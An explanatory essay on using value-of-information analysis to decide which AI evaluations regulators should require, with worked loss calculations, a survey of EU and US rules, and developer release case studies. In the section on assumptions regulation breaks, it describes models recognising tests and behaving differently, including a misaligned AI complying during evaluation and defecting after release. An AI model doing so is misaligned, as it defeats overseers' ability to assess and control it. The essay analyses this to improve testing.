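# Deciding which AI evaluations regulators should require: the value-of-information approach

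## The task: choosing which AI tests the law should demand

An AI evaluation, or test, is a structured procedure that measures what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse or harmful behaviour, such as filtering users' requests or restricting access to the model. Developers have long tested whether a new version of a model is better than the last. In recent years they have also begun to test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. The results can affect the deployment decision, which is whether to release a model widely, release it with restrictions, delay it or withhold it.

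Some governments now require developers to do this testing, and others are considering it. A testing requirement is a legal rule that obliges a developer to run or undergo a specified evaluation. Whoever drafts one has to choose which tests to include, because there are many more possible tests than anyone could run, and each takes money, skilled people and time. The developer bears most of that burden, and the people waiting for the model bear some of it.

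### The main kinds of evaluation

The cheapest tests are knowledge questions, often multiple choice, which check whether a model can identify, for example, why a virology experiment failed. Agent tasks give the model tools, such as a command line, and a many-step goal, such as breaking into a mock computer network. Uplift trials give one group of novices a model and another group only ordinary resources, then compare how far each group gets with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. In red-teaming, testers attack the safeguards and try to get answers that the developer trained the model not to give. Tests of behaviour, or propensity evaluations, put the model in situations where it could deceive its users, cheat or resist a shutdown, and record what it does.

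These tests measure different things. A high score on virology questions shows that the model has the knowledge, but only an uplift trial comes close to showing whether a novice could act on it. Any of these tests can also give misleading results. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, point out that an agent may fail a task because the test software is broken, or because the instructions leave out a file path that the grader expects. They also distinguish evaluation from risk assessment. A risk assessment sets out which harms matter and how much risk is acceptable, while an evaluation checks whether the feared failure happens, how often and under what conditions. A law can require risk assessment and leave the evaluations almost entirely to the developer.

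### What the rules require in December 2026

A duty to test requires a developer to find something out, whereas a duty to disclose requires it only to publish or report what it does and knows, which in principle may not be much. Among the European and American rules for the most capable models, only the EU's contain an outright duty to test.

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Providers must also attack their own models to find weaknesses and document the results. Under *Recital 114*, they should carry out the evaluations particularly before a model's first release on the market. A separate clause requires them to report serious incidents.

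The duty has applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that date on, while older models generally have until 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Nobody could enforce it until 2 August 2026, when the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models, order measures that reduce risk, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes informal compliance talks with providers as its "first tool of choice". The AI Office nevertheless sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

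The Commission can also run evaluations itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it request access as deep as the provider's own employees have, including access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). In urgent cases, where it sees a risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement, the Commission may stop a model from reaching the market while it investigates.

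Most of the detail about testing is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which providers can use to show that they comply with Article 55. Those who don't sign it must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. Under its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), signatories commit to examining four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. For each risk they run evaluations, including some open-ended testing for surprises, and they have to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a realistic misuser could. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most evaluations. Signatories also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless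 the model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the process, or an early search finds nobody qualified.

The Code ties tests to a decision more closely than the other instruments do. Signatories may release a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must withhold or restrict it, add safeguards and assess it again. They then give the AI Office a report with their reasons, the relevant evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Code's weakness is that signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk, although they must justify those criteria to the AI Office.

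California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is mainly a disclosure law, in effect since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists its main parts as published governance frameworks, transparency reports, reporting of critical safety incidents and whistleblower protection. The statutory text, in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), also requires a large developer to follow its published framework, which brings the law closer to a duty to test because any evaluation promised there becomes binding. The developer still decides what to promise. It may also redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit and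 keep the full version for five years, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", a phrase quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, which closely tracks California's law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). One difference that could matter for testing is that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have the power to make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Officials there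 may have to settle details that the legislature left open.

The main federal instrument is a set of promises that creates no new regulatory requirement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. First, the companies monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, a board committee oversees the other three layers.

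It had no dates either until December, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on some with the administration. The companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a first board review by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An audit also doesn't necessarily test the model. An auditor assessing whether controls work might run new evaluations, or might mostly read documents and interview staff.

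Congress has considered AI safety bills but has not passed one. On 29 September, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which reportedly provided for access to models 45 days before release. Warner used a procedure that fails if any senator objects, and Ted Cruz of Texas objected, as Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Cruz was meanwhile negotiating a different bill with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that draft would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Everett and Gold (2026)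 report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

### What the rules leave open

None of these instruments specifies which tests a developer should run, which developers should run them, or how much testing is enough. El Filali and Bedar describe evaluation in current regulation as "indispensable, yet deliberately under-specified". They explain that evaluation is technical and changes fast, so a statute that named particular tests would soon be out of date.

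That is a good reason to keep the names of tests out of statutes, but it leaves the choice to a developer, an auditor or an official at the AI Office, who often doesn't have to give reasons. The EU Code narrows the choice more than Article 55 does, but still leaves it wide. It gives eight examples of evaluation methods, including question sets, red-teaming, uplift studies and simulations. Applying each of them to each of the four named risks would mean 32 testing programmes for one model, before anyone repeats a test on an updated version. The Code requires only methods "appropriate for the model and the systemic risk", and doesn't explain how to decide whether an uplift trial, for example, is appropriate for a given model. The phrase "state of the art" is of limited help too, because it concerns how well to carry out a test more than whether the test is worth carrying out.

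Whom to test is also an open question. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A requirement that those firms can manage may be too much for smaller ones that later cross the same threshold.

If regulators require too little testing, a dangerous model may reach the public. Requiring too much holds back useful models and takes up the time of the few people who know how to test well, perhaps on evaluations whose results anyone could have guessed.

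### The value-of-information answer

Suppose a couple are considering buying an old house and can pay a surveyor to look for subsidence before they sign. The survey is worth its fee only if the report could change their decision. If they would buy the house even with cracked foundations, or have already decided to walk away, they should keep their money. The survey is useful if they are inclined to buy but a bad report would stop them, and its value rises with the cost of a bad purchase.

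Surveyors miss problems and raise false alarms, so a survey is worth less than knowing the state of the foundations for certain. A second surveyor who inspects the same walls in the same way will usually add less than the first did. If another buyer might take the house while the couple wait for the survey, they should count both the delay and the fee against it.

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. For each proposed AI test, a regulator should therefore ask which results would change the deployment decision, how likely those results are, and how much better the decision would then be. A test can be cheap, popular and scientifically respectable and still do badly by this standard. El Filali and Bedar note that frontier models have effectively solved MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge that was once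 a standard measure, so a regulator who required it today would know the result in advance. An uplift trial costs far more but might be well worth it, provided that someone is prepared to hold back or restrict the model if novices do well with the model's help.

AI testing differs from the house survey in one respect. The couple pay for the survey, make the decision and live with the consequences. With AI, the regulator orders the test, the developer pays for it and often makes the first decision about release, and the public bears much of the harm if that decision is wrong. The regulator therefore has to consider other people's gains and losses.

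The method comes from statistics and business research. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer of Harvard Business School showed how to put a value on a sample before taking it, so that a manager could decide whether to collect data and how much. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, generalized the idea in "Information Value Theory" (1966). He used the example of a company bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid. Learning the rivals' lowest bid was worth far more to the company than learning its own costs. Howard argued more broadly that probabilities alone cannot show how much an uncertainty matters, because that depends on the consequences of the decision.

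Oil companies have since used the method to decide whether to pay for a seismic survey before drilling. Health economists use it to judge whether another clinical trial is worth funding, and engineers use it to plan inspections of ageing structures.

Nobody appears to have published such a calculation for an AI testing requirement. The closest work in method is a US Environmental Protection Agency study that compared faster and slower toxicity testing of chemicals. A 2026 paper in *Science* on proportionality is closer in subject. El Filali and Bedar start from the same idea, that evaluation results should feed directly into decisions to release a model, roll it back or give it more autonomy, but they focus on how to test reliably and do not estimate the value of those decisions. A regulator who wants a figure for an AI test must therefore supply most of the inputs, starting with how likely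 the model is to be dangerous and how large the losses from a wrong decision about it would be.

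## Calculating what a test is worth to a decision

Suppose a regulator must decide whether a developer may release a new model widely or only under restrictions, such as vetting customers and blocking some uses. The model is either safe or dangerous in one stated way, for example because it would help a novice make a biological weapon. Before any test, the regulator puts the probability that it is dangerous at 5 percent, which is called the prior probability. All figures in this example are assumptions to illustrate the method, not estimates for a real model.

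The losses, in millions of dollars, depend on both the decision and the truth:

| | Model is dangerous | Model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Wide release | 2,000 | 0 |
| Restricted release | 60 | 60 |

To compare the two options, the regulator calculates the expected loss of each by multiplying every possible loss by its probability and adding the results. The expected loss is 0.05 × $2,000m, or $100m, for wide release and $60m for restricted release. Without more information, the regulator should restrict the model, even though there is a 95 percent chance that the model is safe and the restriction loses $60m without preventing any harm.

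### The value of perfect information

Now suppose the regulator could learn for certain, before deciding, whether the model is dangerous. It would restrict a dangerous model at a cost of $60m and release a safe one at no cost. Since the chance of danger is 5 percent, the expected loss before hearing the answer is 0.05 × 60, or $3m. Perfect information cuts the expected loss from $60m to $3m, so it is worth $57m. In symbols:

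Value of perfect information = L₀ − L₁

L₀ = min(pH, R)

L₁ = pR

Here p is the prior probability of danger, H is the loss from releasing a dangerous model widely, and R is the loss from a restricted release. L₀ is the expected loss with no information, and L₁ is the expected loss with perfect information. The term "min" means the smaller of the two quantities in brackets, because the regulator picks whichever option has the smaller expected loss. (The formula for L₁ assumes that H is larger than R. Otherwise nobody would restrict anything.)

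*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) gives the general version, which works for any number of options. The value of information is the expected loss under current information minus the expected loss given the new information. One of the guide's examples is a policy to cut air pollution that is worth adopting only if it prevents more than 500 strokes. The gain from learning the true number comes only from cases where the true number and the current estimate are on opposite sides of 500.

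No test can be worth more than perfect information, so this figure is a useful first check. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* (2026) uses it to decide when to stop a clinical trial. If even perfect information would be worth less than the cost of continuing, there is no need for the harder calculation of what real data would be worth. In the running example, the regulator could reject any test that costs more than $57m, however accurate it is.

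A test that costs less than $57m has passed only the first check. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for companies deciding which AI projects to try out, treats the value of perfect information only as an upper limit and also examines what the particular experiment could reveal. A "shadow run" that shows a system's errors but not its business value scores zero as evidence about business value, even if knowing that value for certain would be worth a great deal.

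### The value of a real test

Suppose the available test has a sensitivity of 0.9, meaning it flags 90 percent of dangerous models, and a specificity of 0.8, meaning it clears 80 percent of safe ones. Among 1,000 models like this one, 50 of them dangerous and 950 safe, the test would flag 45 dangerous models and 190 safe ones. It would clear the other 5 dangerous models and 760 safe ones.

About 19 percent of the flagged models are dangerous (45 out of 235). The expected loss from releasing one of them widely is about $383m, so the regulator restricts it. Among the cleared models, about 0.65 percent are dangerous (5 out of 765), and the expected loss from releasing one widely is about $13m. That is less than $60m, so the regulator releases them.

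Across the 1,000 models, the regulator restricts 235 at $60m each and releases 5 dangerous ones at $2,000m each. The total is $24,100m, or $24.1m per model. Without the test the figure was $60m, so the test is worth $35.9m, a little under two-thirds of the value of perfect information. The same calculation in symbols is:

Value of the test = L₀ − L₂

L₂ = min(psH, fR) + min(p(1 − s)H, (1 − f)R)

f = ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)

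L₂ is the expected loss with the test, s is sensitivity, c is specificity, and f is the probability that the test flags the model. The first "min" covers the flagged case and the second covers the cleared case, and in each the regulator again takes the option with the lower expected loss. Statisticians call the result the expected value of sample information. They calculate it before anyone runs the test, by averaging over the possible test results.

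About four out of five flags in this example are false alarms, but a flag doesn't change the decision because the regulator would have restricted the model anyway. All of the $35.9m comes from clean results, which allow the regulator to release a model it would otherwise have held back. When the default is to restrict, a safety test is valuable for identifying models that don't need restricting, rather than for catching dangerous ones.

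The test also has costs. Suppose that running it costs $5m and that waiting for the result costs another $8m in lost benefits.

Net benefit of the test = value of the test − C − D

Subtracting the direct cost C ($5m) and the cost of delay D ($8m) from the test's value of $35.9m leaves a net benefit of $22.9m, so the regulator should require the test. Jackson and colleagues use the term "expected net benefit of sampling" for a study's value minus its cost. The cost of delay needs its own estimate because information that arrives late can also lose some of its value.

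Running a test can also cause harm. *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam, 2024) defines the worth of an evaluation as its information gain minus its ethical harm and its cost, all of which evaluators have to forecast. The paper mentions Tesla's testing of self-driving systems on public roads in California, which drew wide criticism after crashes. If a test required people to attempt something close to a real biological weapon, the harm from running it would also have to be subtracted. The running example sets this harm at zero.

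Danger is usually a matter of degree, and several quantities are usually uncertain at once. Analysts then apply the same logic using simulation. In the method Jackson and colleagues describe, a computer draws thousands of possible values for the uncertain quantities, simulates the data a study would produce in each case, and estimates how well the decision-maker would do after seeing the data. Jackson and colleagues also calculate the value of learning just one quantity exactly, which shows where more research would help most.

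### The range of priors in which the test matters

The same test can be worth $35.9m or nothing, depending on how likely the regulator thought it was, before testing, that the model was dangerous. Wide release has an expected loss of pH and restricted release has an expected loss of R, so the two are equal at the break-even probability p = R/H, which is 60/2,000, or 3 percent. Below 3 percent the regulator should release the model widely, and above it the regulator should restrict release.

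*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets its release threshold by the same logic, using the ratio of the costs of the two possible mistakes. In the running example, releasing a dangerous model costs $1,940m more than restricting it, and restricting a safe model wastes $60m. The ratio is about 32 to 1, so wide release makes sense only if the odds of danger are below about 1 to 32, which again is 3 percent. The paper also shows how demanding such thresholds can be. A regulator who starts from even odds, and treats an unsafe release as 100 times worse than a needless delay, needs a clean result from at least 915 trials if the harm would occur in 1 percent of them. At 0.01 percent, the number rises to 92,097, which is beyond current practice.

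A test matters only if one of its results can move the probability of danger across the 3 percent break-even point. This is easiest to check using odds, the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety. The break-even odds are 3/97, or about 0.0309. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the odds after a result as the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is safe. It is s/(1 − c) = 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 for a flag and (1 − s)/c = 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 for a clean result.

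A regulator who thinks danger very unlikely would release the model without a test. Only a flag could change that decision, and only if the prior odds of danger multiplied by 4.5 exceed 0.0309. The prior odds must then be above 0.0309/4.5, or about 0.0069, which is a probability of about 0.7 percent. With a lower prior, even a flag is probably a false alarm, and the regulator should release the model anyway.

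A regulator who would restrict the model without a test should allow wide release only after a clean result, and only if the prior odds of danger multiplied by 0.125 are below 0.0309. The prior odds must therefore be below about 0.247, which is a probability of about 19.8 percent. With a higher prior, a model that passes the test is still too likely to be dangerous to justify wide release.

The table gives the values at several priors, in millions of dollars, with all the other assumptions unchanged.

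| Prior probability of danger | Best choice without a test | Value of perfect information | Value of the test | Net benefit after $13m of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Release | 9.7 | 0 | −13.0 |
| 1% | Release | 19.4 | 5.6 | −7.4 |
| 3% | Either | 58.2 | 40.7 | 27.7 |
| 5% | Restrict | 57.0 | 35.9 | 22.9 |
| 10% | Restrict | 54.0 | 23.8 | 10.8 |
| 20% | Restrict | 48.0 | 0 | −13.0 |

The test is worth most at the break-even point, where the regulator's two options have equal expected value. At a prior of 20 percent, perfect information is still worth $48m, but this test is not accurate enough to capture enough of that value. The large gap between the value of perfect information and the value of this test is a reason to look for a more sensitive one. At a prior of 0.5 percent, even perfect information is worth less than the test's $13m cost, so the regulator should not require any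 test at that price.

Doctors have used this reasoning for decades. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, review its use in deciding whether to treat suspected tuberculosis. For unstable hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis outside the brain, they report a break-even probability of 3.4 percent, close to the 3 percent of the running example. A rapid molecular test can change the treatment decision for these patients when the prior is between 0.08 and 23 percent. For stable patients, the stakes of the decision are different, so the break-even probability is 79.6 percent and the same test can change the decision when the prior is between 8.2 and 97 percent.

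De Rooij and colleagues add that a costly or harmful test may not be worth doing even inside the range. In the running example, testing costs of $13m narrow the range from 0.7–19.8 percent to about 1.4–14.5 percent.

They also found that doctors who estimated a break-even probability by intuition usually put it between 20 and 50 percent, whereas calculations from the harms of the disease and the treatment gave 2 to 3 percent. This may be because doctors mind a death caused by unnecessary treatment more than a death from a disease they failed to treat. A regulator's staff could easily show a similar gap, in either direction, so they should write down the losses and calculate the break-even probability before they discuss any particular test. If the result seems wrong to them, they can look for a loss they left out.

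### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal decision-maker

No value in the table is negative before costs are subtracted. This follows from a theorem that philosophers usually credit to the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1967, although Janina Hosiasson had already proved it in 1931 (Pettigrew, 2024, *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*). If information is free, and you will update your beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose the option with the best expected outcome, looking at the information first is, in expectation, at least as good as deciding without it. It is strictly better if there is some chance that the information will make your original choice no longer the best.

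The reason is that a test adds options and removes none. A regulator with the test can follow any of four policies:

- Restrict whatever the result: expected loss $60m.
- Release whatever the result: $100m.
- Restrict flagged models and release cleared ones: $24.1m.
- Release flagged models and restrict cleared ones: $135.9m.

Without the test, only the two policies that ignore the result are available, and the best of all four policies can't be worse than the best of those two. Skyrms gives the general proof in a few lines in *The Value of Knowledge*. An informed decider can pick the best option for each result, rather than having to pick one option and accept its average over all the possible results.

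The guarantee applies to the expected outcome, so true information can still lead to a worse decision in a particular case. There is a 0.5 percent chance that the model is dangerous but passes the test, in which case the regulator releases a model it would otherwise have restricted and loses an extra $1,940m. There is a 76 percent chance that the model is safe and passes, which saves $60m. Weighted by probability, the savings are $45.6m and the extra losses are $9.7m, which gives the same $35.9m difference as before. If a model passed its test and then caused a disaster, the test would have done harm in that instance, but it could still have been the correct test to require.

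The theorem also depends on a particular account of rational choice. Pettigrew notes that the result differs under some rival theories, such as Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which can give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Skyrms shows that the theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what it would indicate about the world. A regulator who minimises expected loss can ignore both exceptions, but one who thinks catastrophes deserve more weight than expected loss gives them can't assume the theorem still holds.

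### When one test beats another for every decision

Regulators usually have to choose between tests, and they can sometimes rank them without specifying the decision the results will inform. The statistician David Blackwell defined one experiment as more informative than another if it lets people do at least as well in every possible decision. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) sets out the central result that this holds exactly when one could reproduce the less informative experiment's results by adding random noise to those of the more informative one.

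A rival test with a sensitivity of 0.45 and a specificity of 0.9 raises half as many false alarms as the test in the running example, but its results can't be more useful for any decision or any prior. Anyone could match its error rates by running the original test and tossing a coin to decide whether to ignore each flag. That would halve both the share of dangerous models flagged, to 0.45, and the share of safe models flagged, to 0.1. Since the rival is equivalent to the original test with information thrown away, even a regulator worried about holding back safe models would have no reason to prefer it unless it were cheaper or quicker.

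Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that the two definitions match when the world has only two possible states, such as dangerous and safe. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he showed that the comparison in this case depends only on the two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) states the condition using a curve that shows the share of dangerous models a test catches at each rate of false alarms. One test is better than another if its curve is nowhere lower than the other's.

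When two tests each return only a flag or a clean result, one is at least as useful as the other for every decision if a flag from it is at least as strong a sign of danger and a clean result from it is at least as strong a sign of safety. This means its likelihood ratio is at least as high for a flag and at least as low for a clean result.

Many pairs of tests fail this check. One such pair is the test in the running example, here called the broad test, and a strict test with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.98. A flag from the strict test is much stronger evidence of danger than a flag from the broad test (a likelihood ratio of 30 versus 4.5), but a clean result is weaker evidence of safety (about 0.41 versus 0.125). At a prior of 5 percent, the broad test is worth $35.9m and the strict test $17.1m. At 0.5 percent, the broad test is worth nothing and the strict test $4.6m. The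 ranking switches at a prior of about 1.8 percent.

Changing the losses can also reverse a ranking. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), which compares sources of information for medical judgments, points out that if neither of two sources dominates the other, no ranking holds in every context, because the better source depends on the threshold at which a doctor would intervene.

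*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that no single metric can compare different evaluations, because their informational value has several dimensions. Blackwell's work suggests that better measurement alone won't remove this problem. A single score would rank every pair of tests, but some pairs can't be ranked until the regulator states the decision, the losses and the prior. The value of each test is then a single number, though only for that decision.

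### The assumptions that regulation breaks

The calculation so far, like the house survey, has a single decision-maker. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) instead treats regulation as a principal-agent problem, in which the agent knows more than the principal and may want something else. It identifies information asymmetry as the core challenge of regulating AI. In the running example, suppose that the developer makes the release decision and expects to bear all of the $60m cost of restriction but only $200m of the $2,000m loss. Its break-even probability is then 60/200, or 30 percent. A flag raises the probability of danger to 19 percent, which is alarming to the public but well below the developer's threshold. Because the developer releases the model whatever the test shows, the test is worth nothing to anyone.

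Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove a similar result for companies that monitor AI agents already in use. If the company cannot repair an agent, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, evaluation has no gross value, so the company loses whatever it spends on it, however large the sample. They conclude that a company cannot judge its evaluation budget separately from its repair budget. Tests likewise have no gross value for a regulator that can order them but lacks the power or staff to act on the results.

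Rules can also force the wrong response. Suppose a law required the regulator to allow wide release of any model that passed the broad test. If a model had a 30 percent prior chance of being dangerous, a clean result would still leave about a 5 percent chance, and the regulator should restrict it. Following the law would raise the expected loss by about $25m compared with restricting the model without testing it. Good's theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that the decision-maker is free to ignore the result.

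Another assumption is that testing does not change the thing tested. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure it works. AI tests have a subtler version of this problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models are increasingly likely to recognise certain tasks as tests and to behave differently than in ordinary use. To account for such behaviour, *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) models an evaluation as a game between an evaluator and an AI that may be misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend). The AI may comply during the test and defect after release. The test's sensitivity then depends partly on what the AI does, so it can fall even if the test stays the same.

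A mistaken belief about sensitivity can make even a free test harmful. Suppose the regulator believes the broad test has a sensitivity of 0.9, but dangerous models often recognise it and the true figure is 0.5. The regulator still releases every model the test clears, including half of the dangerous ones. The expected loss is $62.9m, which is worse than the $60m from restricting every model without a test. In this example the test does net harm, even before counting its cost, whenever the true sensitivity is below about 53 percent. A regulator who knew the true figure was 0.5 would ignore the result and lose only the cost of the test. The estimate of a test's accuracy therefore deserves as much scrutiny as its result.

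The model may also change between the test and the decision, or afterwards. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews, using human ratings of 2,611 recordings, and found that its reliability changed materially even between the company's logged updates. They estimate that after about five weeks the uncertainty about its reliability had grown as large as the biggest change they saw around any logged update, though they call this figure imprecise. A regulator who relies on a test result after it has gone out of date is in effect using a less accurate test, and should value the test less.

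## Stating which deployment decision the test could change

In the running example, the regulator restricts a flagged model and releases a cleared one. Real testing requirements rarely include a rule like this for using the result. Before anyone can estimate a test's value, someone has to write down who will decide, what the options are, and which result would lead to which option.

### Fixing the decision before designing the test

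Gekker, Segal and colleagues design AI evaluations at the company Pattern Labs. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), they recommend stating which deployment decision a test could change before building the test. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system, and fears that it could help software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure.

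The official first settles whether the result alone will determine the decision or whether experts will interpret it. Next, the official narrows the threat. In the example, the attacker is an insider at the plant, so there is little point in testing whether the model can research the target from outside. It is more useful to test whether the model can help the insider move between computers on the network. The official then sets a threshold. As an illustration, Gekker and colleagues suggest that the model is too dangerous if 10 percent of its attempts produce code that spreads through the network and does damage, such as wiping a server.

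The decision also affects how the test should be scored. A pass or fail on the whole task may be enough if the regulator is worried about a model that attacks on its own. If the worry is that a model will help a human attacker, the test should give credit for each completed step, because the human might manage the rest. A regulator who adopts an existing test may get a score designed for a different decision.

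Gekker and colleagues recommend that everyone agree on the threshold while the test is still being designed. Disagreement does much less harm at that stage than once the result is in, when a release may be waiting and each side can see which answer suits it. They base this advice on experience and leave experimental validation to future work.

The options can include more than releasing or blocking a model. El Filali and Bedar's list, for example, includes reducing an agent's autonomy and sending its work to a human for review. A test can also be useful without affecting release. *From More to Better* (2026), on evaluation in product development, describes a debugging test that helps developers fix a weakness in a coding agent. Whether the weakness should block a launch depends on how often users would encounter it and how serious the consequences would be. Regulators have less reason to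 require such a test, since the developer will probably run it anyway.

The regulator also needs to state what it will do if the result is inconclusive. In the running example, it could state that a model counts as flagged if the test doesn't produce a usable result.

### What test results changed at four releases

Developers' documents show what they did with their evaluation results at four prominent releases. The last column of the table is inferred from the timing and the developers' stated reasons.

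| Release | Main evidence | What the developer did | Would it probably have done so anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Mixed results on biological weapons, some near or over the danger line | Released it with stricter safeguards | Yes |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Small gains over earlier models in biology | Released it with stricter safeguards | Probably |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers | Gave it only to selected partners | Probably not |
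| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Strong hacking ability and a worrying result in virus design | Released it with broad filters | Yes for the hacking filter, less clearly for the biology filter |

For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran an uplift trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average. Those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 percent, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had judged that the risk would be acceptable up to 2.8 times, so the result was within the limit. The company still decided that it was too close to the limit to rule out danger, which is understandable with groups that small. Other results were mixed. The model scored 0.83 on one long virology task, where anything above 0.80 counted as evidence of danger, but it beat experts on only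 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below the threshold of 27.

An earlier model's results seem to have influenced Anthropic's choice of safeguards for Opus 4 more than Opus 4's own results, which probably didn't decide the matter. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company made the choice after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had shown some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. It decided then to apply the stricter safeguards to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established that they were necessary.

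The trial may have been more useful for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic tested alongside Opus 4. Participants with Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high as the control group, and Anthropic concluded that the model did not need the stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that its policy required those safeguards for any model it had not shown to be sufficiently far below the danger threshold, so a clean result was the valuable one, as in the running example.

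OpenAI's ChatGPT agent can browse websites and use software on a user's behalf. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and a High rating brings extra safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent* states that the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this but rated it High as a precaution. The agent was no better than earlier models at solving virology laboratory problems, but it correctly answered four of ten hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, while the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.

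OpenAI reasoned that its previous models were already close to the threshold and that several small improvements could add up to a dangerous one. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the agent performed much like o3 overall on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests. The company had also been working on biological safeguards for more than a year. Probably no realistic set of scores would have led it to release the agent without those safeguards.

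### Adding safeguards because danger cannot be ruled out

Both companies added safeguards without establishing that their models were dangerous, a practice known as precautionary activation. OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating for the same reason. By December 2025 the company was assuming that its new models could pose a high risk, as Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025). In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, praised the ChatGPT agent decision as an example for other developers to follow.

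In the running example, a precaution can make a capability test unnecessary. Suppose the regulator has a third option, wide release with a filter meant to block dangerous requests. As before, the figures are assumptions. The filter costs $10m in lost legitimate use. There is a 90 percent chance that it prevents all the harm, and a 10 percent chance that it has a flaw and prevents none.

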